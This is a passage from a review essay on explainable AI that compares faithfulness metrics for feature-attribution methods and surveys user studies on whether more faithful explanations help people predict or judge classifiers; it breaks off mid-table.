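PGI may have failed because it measures how sensitive the model is to noise in a feature rather than how much the feature contributes to the score. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 5 and a value of 0.1, and another has a coefficient of 1 and a value of 2. Their contributions are 0.5 and 2, so the second feature should rank first. But the same amount of noise changes the model's raw score five times as much when it is added to the first feature. PGI therefore favours features with large coefficients, whatever their values. Those coefficients are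 the same for every input, so replacing an input's explanation with another input's needn't lower PGI.

Bottleneck distance has a more basic flaw. Barr and colleagues use it to rate a set of explanations by how close that set is to the other candidates, so if most candidates are bad, a bad one will probably get the best rating.

### Comparisons on tables and documents

Barr and colleagues also ranked explanations for five datasets, using SHAP and integrated gradients with several baselines. The three measures showed little agreement, for both logistic regression and neural networks. Changing the settings of a single measure could also change the ranking. For a neural network that detects spam email, one baseline for integrated gradients scored best on PGI when Barr and colleagues perturbed up to 11 features, another for 12 to 41 features, and a third beyond that. With one type of noise, random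 scores did better than one of the real baselines.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues ran a larger comparison in May 2026, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, with 32 datasets, three types of model and three explanation methods. They used the faithfulness estimate and selectivity. Selectivity replaces features one after another in ranked order, and a lower score is better, as with the deletion area. They grouped the results into ten bands by how well the models performed.

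On inputs that all the models classified correctly, KernelSHAP beat LIME on the faithfulness estimate in all ten bands, but LIME beat KernelSHAP on selectivity in eight. The gaps in selectivity were small, at most 0.033, and each dataset supplied only about five inputs per class, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. On inputs that all the models misclassified, KernelSHAP led on the faithfulness estimate in nine bands, while LIME led on selectivity in six and KernelSHAP in three.

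Feature ablation, which scores each feature by replacing only that feature, had average faithfulness estimates of 0.79 to 0.99 across the bands in both groups of inputs, far above the other two methods. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the method and the measure. The faithfulness estimate also replaces one feature at a time, so it largely repeats the calculation that produced the scores. Rawal and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of noise can make PGI match SHAP or LIME exactly, which gives the matched method a perfect score.

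Other comparisons found more agreement. *DocXEval* (2026), which covers models that read documents, reports strong correlations among five measures, including AOPC, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a small model and tests how well that model predicts the black box's output on new data. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with faithfulness correlation. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 measures on nine explanation methods and three dummy methods, such as random maps. Some measures agreed so closely that using both may be redundant, and the dummy methods exposed weaknesses in some of the rankings.

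### Three choices inside every measure

Shanklin and colleagues, in their November 2026 analysis, ask what the measures would have to share in order to agree. They call two measures F and F′ rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model score, one input and one pair of explanations, e and e′, such that

$$e \succ_F e' \quad\text{and}\quad e' \succ_{F'} e.$$

They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict with one another in this way. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing only feature 1 lowers the score by 12, and removing only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. When only two features are left, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. In this example, infidelity is measured by changing one feature at a time, and the other two measures use the top two features.

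| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The attributions in the top row exactly match the effects of single removals, but features 1 and 2 by themselves give a score of only 1. A single reversal is enough for rank non-equivalence, so two rank-non-equivalent measures could still agree on nearly every real explanation.

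To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues write measures in a common form:

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr].$$

Choosing a measure means choosing a distribution ν, a rule ℓ and an operation 𝒜. The distribution determines which altered inputs we compare with the original. The rule gives each comparison ω a mark, which is high if the model's response supports the explanation. The operation combines the marks into one score.

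Infidelity fits this form as follows. We draw a random change I and compare the input x with x − I. The attributions φ predict that the model's score s will fall by φ<sup>⊤</sup>I, so the mark is minus the squared error of that prediction:

$$\ell = -\bigl(s(x)-s(x-I)-\phi^{\top}I\bigr)^2.$$

We then average the marks over many changes. The explanation affects the marks, but it has no influence on which inputs we compare.

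In comprehensiveness, the explanation chooses the comparison. There is just one altered input, x′, which is x without the selected features. The mark is s(x) − s(x′), the fall in the model's score, and with a single comparison the average is simply that mark. Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight measures in this way, including these five:

| Measure | Inputs compared with the original | Favourable response | How the marks combine |
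|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | score changes by the predicted amount | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of features replaced | score falls more for groups with larger total attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features removed | score falls | one comparison |
| AOPC | top features replaced, in growing numbers | score falls | average |
| Sufficiency | only selected features kept | score stays high | one comparison |

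Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same definition of a favourable response and differ only in the inputs they compare. The form doesn't cover tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR, because they change the model as well as the input.

### Faulty instruments or different questions

Disagreement between measures has two main interpretations. Faithfulness may be a single quantity that some measures capture inaccurately, in which case researchers should look for the most accurate measure. Or "faithful" may have several meanings, and each measure may test a different one. If so, researchers should decide what they want to know.

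Shanklin and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They argue that their reconstructions reproduce each measure's ranking exactly, so the measures differ in the quantity they define rather than in how well they calculate it. This argument isn't conclusive, because measures with different formulas could still be imperfect guides to one underlying property. For example, the height of a mercury column and the resistance of a wire are different quantities, but both can measure temperature.

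Their other argument is stronger. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of important features doesn't specify what is being claimed about them. The spam filter example supports this. We know the filter's formula, and each altered message is a legitimate input, so there is no measurement error, yet sufficiency and comprehensiveness still give their best scores to different features.

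On real models, we would need to look at how the measures correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which concerns tests of language models' abilities, describes the usual standard in the social sciences. Measures of the same thing should correlate, and more strongly than measures of different things do. The faulty-instrument interpretation would gain support if measures with different formulas agreed more closely once researchers removed known errors, such as those from unfamiliar inputs, or if the same measures kept identifying the right explanation in models with planted behaviour while others kept failing.

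If the measures capture different properties, they should sometimes rank methods in opposite orders, and we should be able to predict when. For example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness should disagree in this way when several words are each enough for a prediction. Better measurement wouldn't remove these reversals. Measures of similar properties should also agree more closely, and each measure should best predict success on tasks that depend on the property it captures. Chen and colleagues' finding that LIME was the best method for one task and the worst for another fits this, although they tested usefulness rather than faithfulness.

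The results from *DocXEval* don't fit either interpretation well. Faithfulness correlation, AOPC and sufficiency agreed strongly, even though they are designed to measure different things. Infidelity, which is designed to measure much the same thing as faithfulness correlation, didn't agree with any of the other measures. It also failed to distinguish reliably between the explanation methods, which suggests that it is a poor measure, at least with the settings used there. The agreement among the other measures is only modest evidence that they capture a shared quantity, because they all alter the input in similar ways and could share the same errors.

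Both problems therefore seem real. Bottleneck distance and the measure based on removing one word work poorly for almost any question about faithfulness. But PGI's odd behaviour on misplaced explanations is what we would expect from a measure of sensitivity to noise.

### What it takes to call one method more faithful

A claim that one method is more faithful than another should specify the question the feature rankings are meant to answer. That question might be which features would change the output if removed, which would be enough to preserve it, or how to divide the output's difference from a baseline among the features. Shanklin and colleagues suggest choosing the question according to the explanation's purpose when possible, and they test this idea on notices to rejected loan applicants.

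The claim also needs to specify the model, the set of inputs and the settings of the explanation methods. It should be clear whether the claim applies to the average input or to each individual one, because Tomsett and colleagues found that the order varied a lot between images. Settings matter because Pereira and colleagues suspect that LIME did badly on the faithfulness estimate partly because they set a narrow neighbourhood around each input, so their result may not hold for LIME with other settings.

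To identify a measure, readers need to know its name, how many features the researchers removed, what values replaced them and which output the researchers tracked. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to the replacement values. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard template that also lists a measure's known failures and, when measures disagree, states which property takes priority and why.

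Finally, the order of the methods should stay the same under changes that don't alter the question, such as a new sample of inputs, another random seed or an equally realistic replacement value. If A and B swap places after one of these changes, the evidence doesn't support the claim. The claim can still hold for the original question if they swap only when the question changes, say from removing features to keeping them.

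Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports each method's average rank and how much its rank varies between measures. The variation is useful because an average can hide disagreement. For example, a method that ranks first on sufficiency and ninth on comprehensiveness has an average rank of five, and a user who sees only that average can't tell how the method ranked on either measure.

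By these standards, Pereira and colleagues' results support the claim that KernelSHAP's scores tracked the effect of replacing one feature at a time better than LIME's did, on inputs that all three models classified correctly and with the settings used. They don't show that KernelSHAP is more faithful than LIME in general.

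## Experiments that set how correct the explanation is

To test whether a more faithful ranking causes people to understand a model better or worse, researchers have to give them explanations that differ only in faithfulness. Comparing LIME with SHAP doesn't isolate faithfulness, because their outputs also look different and highlight different amounts of the input. In the experiments in this section, the researchers set how correct each explanation was, so they could vary faithfulness without changing anything else.

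### Predicting the model as a test of understanding

Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, is the usual test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes it as a shift from internal faithfulness to usefulness, because an explanation passes if it lets someone reproduce the model's behaviour on new inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions another view, that predictability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. That view is risky when we don't know how faithful an explanation is, because people can predict the model's output well from an unfaithful one. When researchers set the explanation's correctness themselves, they can use forward simulation purely to measure what people learned.

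The test has other weaknesses. Anyone who can recognise a dog can predict most outputs of a good dog classifier without learning how it works. Some researchers therefore test people before and after they see explanations, to measure how much the explanations improve their predictions. An explanation can also give away the output, as LIME's scores probably did for the simulated participants described earlier.

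Predicting a model's decisions is also only one part of understanding it. The spam filter described earlier checks only for "free", but someone could predict its decisions from "winner" and still be wrong about what it relies on.

### A task that people can't solve by eye

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a task in which prior knowledge couldn't help and the explanation didn't reveal the answer. Participants saw a line graph covered by a heat map and predicted whether an AI would label the graph A or B. Each line moved up and down at random over 200 time points. Baer and colleagues added a peak to every class A graph and a valley to every class B graph, each 30 points wide and randomly placed. The random movement produced similar peaks and valleys, so the added one was hard to find without help. The heat map showed where to look but not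 whether to look for a peak or a valley.

No AI was involved. The added peak or valley determined the label, so the researchers knew what a correct explanation would highlight. To make an explanation less correct, they shifted the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. They gave all the heat maps the same kind of noise and smoothing so that the maps looked alike at every level of correctness.

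The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw only one level of correctness. Each participant made 20 training predictions, learning the AI's label after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Half of the graphs belonged to each class, so guessing would score 0.50 on average.

| Correctness | People | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
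|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues registered five comparisons before collecting data. For each, they tested whether the group with less correct explanations did worse, and whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more, which is two extra errors in 20 predictions.

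| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | no meaningful difference |

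A "meaningful reduction" here is a statistically significant drop that might be as large as 10 points. Each of the three drops could also be smaller, because its interval includes smaller values. Still, people clearly predicted the AI better when explanations were fully correct than when they were 70% or 55% correct.

The comparison between 85% and 100% does not show that small errors do no harm. The best estimate is that they caused a loss of 6.6 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 15 points to a slight gain. Baer and colleagues could not rule out a drop of 10 points, which they needed to do to conclude that the difference was negligible.

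The study was too small to settle this. Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 0.173, but the scores in the 100% group varied much more. Given the variation they found, a study of this size would detect a true drop of 6.6 points only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 125 people per group.

Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference, because people's accuracy was about the same at 70% and 55%. But accuracy may instead decline steadily until it reaches chance. The estimated drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, which left the 70% group only 4.4 points above chance. Another drop of 10 points would have put accuracy below chance, and a shifted heat map would not obviously make people do worse than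 guessing.

### Some people learned and others didn't

The 51 people given fully correct explanations averaged 69%, but many of them stayed near chance while 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right. Someone guessing would score that high only about 0.6% of the time. In the groups whose explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

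Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed to learn from correct explanations. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the heat map, not the shape of the graph, so they may have had trouble understanding what the heat map was for. The heat map also showed people only where to look, and they had to work out for themselves that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. Feature rankings have the same limitation, because they show which features matter but not how.

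The results also don't show whether poor explanations stopped people from learning the rule or from applying it. At 55% correctness, more than half of the highlighted region still covered the peak or valley, so someone who already knew the rule might have done fairly well. Researchers could check this by training everyone with correct explanations and lowering their correctness only in the test.

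Many people who predicted well didn't correctly name the rule. Of the 23 high scorers in the 100% group, 12 correctly said that the AI used peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 named no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned to use the heat map without understanding the rule, and some may have understood it but struggled to put it into words.

Conversely, of the 17 people who named the rule at 85% correctness, only 8 got at least 16 predictions right. Baer and colleagues accepted brief answers that mentioned "peaks", so some of these people may have had only a vague idea of the rule. Slightly more people named the rule at 85% than at 100%, which is another reason not to treat the 6.6-point drop as established.

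People's ratings of their own understanding poorly reflected how well they could predict the AI. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, although the predictions of these last two groups were close to guessing.

With fully correct explanations, the correlations between test accuracy and five ratings, including understanding and helpfulness, ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups they were mostly near zero. This was almost inevitable in the 70% and 55% groups, where accuracy had standard deviations of 0.131 and 0.125. Pure guessing on 20 questions would produce 0.112, so participants in these groups differed little in real ability. The 85% group is more informative because its scores varied more, and most of its ratings were still only weakly related to accuracy.

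### How far the result extends

The experiment shows that errors in an explanation can stop people from learning to predict an AI. It covers only one kind of error, in which the highlight was always shifted by the same amount and stayed close to the right place. A real method might highlight the right feature for most inputs and an unrelated one for the rest. Its average overlap could also be 85%, but people might find it easier or harder to learn from. Real methods can also scatter importance over many features or consistently favour the wrong one.

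The rule was also simple, since one peak or valley decided every label. A trained model may combine hundreds of features, and we don't know whether people would tolerate more or less error in explanations of such a model. We also can't convert an overlap of 85% into a deletion area or any other score from a removal test, so we can't tell from these results what score a method needs.

Every group saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether a 55% correct heat map is worse than no heat map. People without one might have learned nothing, or might have looked over the whole graph and noticed the peaks.

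Finally, the supposed AI always followed the rule that defined the two classes, so a correct explanation of the AI also described the task correctly. A correct explanation of a real model may not. If a classifier recognises birds by the branches behind them, a faithful explanation will highlight the branches, which would mislead someone learning to recognise birds. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately.

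### Right and wrong explanations of an AI's advice

Other researchers have compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones. They showed people the AI's answer along with the explanation, then measured whether people completed a task correctly. This doesn't measure whether people understand the AI, because someone who accepts every answer from an accurate AI will do well without understanding it.

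In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds in 12 photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and half of the explanations were incorrect for both the right and the wrong answers. Some participants saw a written description of the bird, while others saw the three training images most similar to the photograph.

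Non-experts got 48.8% of the birds right with correct descriptions and 42.9% with incorrect ones. They got 49.3% right with correct example images and 36.7% with incorrect ones. Morrison and colleagues tested whether accuracy differed significantly between experts and non-experts, but not between correct and incorrect explanations. They did find that non-experts accepted correct advice significantly more often when the example images were also correct.

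Correct explanations can also lead experts to abandon right answers. In a bird identification task, the AI's explanation consisted of three example images, and it counted as correct if all three showed the species the AI had named. When the AI was wrong, a "correct" explanation therefore showed three pictures of the wrong species, which made the mistake look convincing. When the AI disagreed with experts who had identified the bird correctly, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the explanation was incorrect, but only 29% of the time if it was correct.

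That definition of correctness differs from faithfulness. An example-based explanation counted as incorrect if at least two of its three images showed a different species from the one the AI had named. The same procedure selected the images for correct and incorrect explanations, by comparing features that a neural network had extracted from the photographs, so a mixed set of species could accurately show which photographs had similar features. A written description counted as incorrect if it contradicted a field guide, whether or not it was true of the model.

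*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wrong explanations do lasting damage. Its 160 participants classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. The AI's answers were always right. GPT-4o wrote both the correct explanations and the incorrect ones, which described features of the other styles.

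| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change from before, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 13.8 |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 13.7 |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 11.2 |

While people had the AI's help, those with incorrect explanations did significantly worse than those with correct ones. The AI was always right, so every mistake in these groups was a rejection of a correct answer. The incorrect explanations probably made some people doubt the AI, but that is little evidence of whether they understood it. People with incorrect explanations weren't significantly less accurate than people who saw the AI's answer with no explanation.

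The results don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later. The 9.2-point gap in later accuracy between the two explanation groups wasn't statistically significant, and Spitzer and colleagues report that the data don't support their hypothesis. The figures in the table also imply that the group with correct explanations was already 6.7 points ahead before it had any help, so the two groups improved by similar amounts.

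Spitzer and colleagues found somewhat better evidence of harm when they asked people to describe the three styles. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly lower than the 62.4% for people who had seen only the AI's answers. People who had seen correct explanations scored 60.0%, which wasn't significantly higher than the score for incorrect ones. These scores measure knowledge of architecture, which GPT-4o's explanations could improve or damage even if they didn't reflect how it had reached its answers.

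Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence. A simulated version of ChatGPT answered 13 of the puzzles correctly, with misleading explanations for six of them. In one puzzle, the task was to find the word that didn't belong. The simulated AI correctly chose "flowers" but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

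The students got significantly fewer answers right when correct advice came with a misleading explanation. Their confidence didn't fall significantly, which Cabitza and colleagues take as evidence that the students hadn't noticed the problem. But 22 students are too few to show that confidence stayed the same, and it may have fallen (p = 0.086). The misleading and correct explanations also accompanied different puzzles, so some of the gap in accuracy may be due to differences in difficulty. Cabitza and colleagues call the study exploratory.

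These three studies support the claim that a bad explanation can lead people to reject good advice. They don't show that people learn more about a model from a more faithful explanation, because they neither varied faithfulness to the model nor tested whether people could predict the model's behavior.

### Why trust can move in the other direction

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied faithfulness using trained models. They recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid responses. The participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with help from one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The least accurate was a copy of the best one, trained on reversed labels.

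Each person saw tweets with either four highlighted words that were important to the classifier, four random words highlighted, or no highlights. To check the difference in faithfulness, Papenmeier and colleagues gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers gave the same answer as for the whole tweet 97% to 100% of the time with the faithful highlights, and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones. This is a sufficiency test, so other words might have passed it too.

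The table shows average trust scores from a questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Random highlights led to less trust than faithful ones only for the classifier with 76% accuracy. Faithful highlights never led to more trust than showing no highlights.

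Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people changed a correct label to follow a mistake by the classifier. With the 97% accurate classifier, people did this in 36% of possible cases when shown faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. People without highlights were the least likely to follow a mistake, even though they reported the most trust on the questionnaire. These percentages are uncertain because such an accurate classifier makes almost no mistakes in 15 tweets, and Papenmeier and colleagues say the measure needs further validation.

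The reversed classifier shows why people's trust in a classifier can differ from their understanding of it. It nearly always gave the opposite answer to the best classifier, so the two were equally predictable. But participants rated its predictability at 1.8 to 2.1 on average, compared with 2.9 to 3.2 for the best classifier. Someone who worked out that it labeled offensive tweets harmless and harmless tweets offensive could predict almost every output, and would have good reason not to trust it.

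A change in people's trust in a model doesn't show whether they understand it better or worse. An explanation that helps people understand a bad model should generally make them trust it less, and a faithful explanation of a good model might also reduce trust if the model relies on words that seem strange to a person. A convincing explanation can raise trust even if it is false. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, average trust was 48.8% with correct explanations and 47.1% with incorrect ones, both slightly higher than the 44.7% among people who saw only the AI's answers.

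People's prior knowledge also affects how an explanation changes their trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students chest X-rays with heat maps presented as explaining a model's diagnosis. Some heat maps highlighted the medically relevant area and others an irrelevant one. Each came with a very high or very low score for how faithfully it reflected the model. The researchers had invented both the heat maps and the scores. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate and asked whether they would recommend it, on a scale from −2 to 2.

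| Change | Drop in doctors' trust | Drop in students' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to irrelevant area, high faithfulness score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Relevant to irrelevant area, low faithfulness score | 1.11 | 0 |
| High to low faithfulness score, relevant area | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| High to low faithfulness score, irrelevant area | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Only the top two drops in the doctors' column were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation matches their knowledge, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about laypeople is weak. The students' trust in the X-ray models hardly changed with the faithfulness score. When doctors judged the sex of butterflies without having learned how, only one of two comparisons showed a significant drop in their trust when the score was low.

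Part of the doctors' response was reasonable, though Han and colleagues treat it as a bias. If a highly faithful heat map shows that a model relies on an irrelevant part of an X-ray, a doctor should be suspicious of the model. The 1.11-point drop is harder to justify. The doctors could see from the low faithfulness scores that those heat maps were a poor guide to the model, so the highlighted area shouldn't have mattered. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were more important to them than "any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

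## User studies that compare existing methods

Baer and colleagues isolated the effect of correctness by shifting heat maps by hand, but no real method produces those maps. Other researchers have shown people the output of real methods to test whether the methods with better faithfulness scores also help people understand a model better. They mostly used image classifiers from the 2010s, and one group used BERT, an early language model. Their results may not apply to the much larger models now in use.

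In an early test, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), fifty people looked at heat maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and judged which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. The researchers knew the approximate answer, and the maps conveyed it 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

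### Learning to predict an image classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study, with 1,150 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared six methods on three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier, InceptionV1, had learned from biased photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves.** The classifier told apart two plant families that look alike to non-experts, apparently by fine details such as veins.
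- **Foxes.** The classifier, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong about half of the images, so recognising the animal wasn't enough.

Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. One comparison group never saw maps, and another saw maps of visually striking regions, produced without using the classifier. After screening out careless participants, Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per group on each task.

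They define the usefulness of a method after K training examples as

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P(\text{person predicts the classifier correctly, trained with explanations})}{P(\text{person predicts the classifier correctly, trained without explanations})}.$$

The overall utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios for K = 5, 10 and 15, scaled so that 1 means no benefit. On the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three tests, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and the utility score is 1.34.

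An asterisk in the table marks a significant improvement over no maps.

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradients times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

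No method improved on the baseline for the foxes. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one with a significant benefit on both of the other tasks. But small differences in score determined which benefits counted as significant. On the leaves, integrated gradients' 1.11 was significant and Grad-CAM's 1.10 was not. Grad-CAM also has a higher average than SmoothGrad over the two tasks.

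Plain gradients tied for last among the real methods on the husky task but tied for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that gradient maps break up a large region, such as a snowy background, into confusing specks but suit fine details like veins. Grad-CAM and occlusion produce coarse maps, which suit large regions better than fine details.

To see whether faithfulness explained these results, Colin and colleagues computed each method's deletion area on each task. Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Some of the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful on the husky and leaf tasks. In an appendix, they repeat the comparison with the insertion area and with μFidelity, a version of the faithfulness correlation described earlier, and neither predicted usefulness any better. They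 infer that focusing too much on faithfulness seems to make methods less useful, but six methods per task is limited evidence for that conclusion.

### Where to look, but not what to look for

Colin and colleagues propose another reason for the failure on foxes, which is that a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. This matters little when the map highlights snow for one class and grass for the other, but it matters a lot when the map highlights ears for both.

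Colin and colleagues used LPIPS, a program that estimates how different two image patches look to a person, to compare the patches each method highlighted in one class with those it highlighted in the other. Similarity ranged from 0.241 to 0.309 on the husky task and from 0.378 to 0.410 on the fox task. On the husky task, the methods whose patches differed most between classes were also the most useful. The researchers suggest that above some level of similarity, heat maps stop helping, however faithful they are.

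The leaf results are evidence against a fixed similarity threshold. On the leaves, the patches that integrated gradients highlighted had a similarity of 0.411, higher than for any method on the foxes, yet those maps significantly improved people's predictions. The tasks also used different images and classifiers, so something other than similarity may explain the failure on foxes. Many people in Baer and colleagues' experiment learned to predict the labels from heat maps that show only location, so such maps can be enough.

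Fel, a co-author of the study, has since pursued the idea. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents CRAFT, a method that extracts the visual concepts a classifier uses and scores the importance of each. Fel also shows that the scoring step in such methods is itself a form of feature attribution, so whether the scores are faithful remains a question.

### Judging whether a classifier is right

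In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 lay participants a more practical task. For each photograph, participants saw the label that a ResNet-34 classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, then decided whether the label was right. About half of them judged labels for ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the others judged dog-breed labels. Some photographs had tiny alterations designed to fool the classifier.

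Most participants also saw one of four explanations: a map from Grad-CAM, a map from extremal perturbation (which searches for a small region that keeps the classifier's confidence high), the three most similar training images with the same label, or a map of the most prominent object from a program that ignores the classifier. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
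|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar training images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM maps. On dog breeds, people shown either similar training images or extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than those shown no explanation. In a separate test of 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw training images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time.

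Grad-CAM never clearly beat the map that ignores the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results for ordinary ImageNet photographs by how often each kind of case occurs, people who saw heat maps did up to 4 points better than people who saw only the label and confidence. But the map that ignores the classifier helped too, so at least part of the benefit may come from pointing out the main object rather than from faithfulness.

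Nguyen and colleagues also report that automatic scores for heat maps correlate poorly with people's accuracy, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. These scores measured how well each map matched a box that a person had drawn around the object, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. The result shows that matching a human's box is a poor guide to usefulness, but leaves open whether removal tests, which measure faithfulness, are a better one.

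Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, did include removal tests. They compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation on a ResNet50 classifier. The participants were 166 graduates in information technology. For each of 12 image classes, they saw three photographs with heat maps, then estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

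Ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM did best on the tasks, though its lead over guided backpropagation in predicting individual photographs wasn't significant. Guided backpropagation, however, came first on four of seven computed measures. Kares and colleagues conclude that such measures can't replace user studies.

But only three of the seven measures assessed faithfulness. The other four assessed how concentrated the maps were, how much they changed when the image changed slightly, and how well they matched human-drawn boxes. The table shows the faithfulness measures and the task results. Monotonicity is a correlation between the map's values and the classifier's confidence as pixels are added back to the image.

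| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.127 | 0.734 | 18.1 points | 37% |
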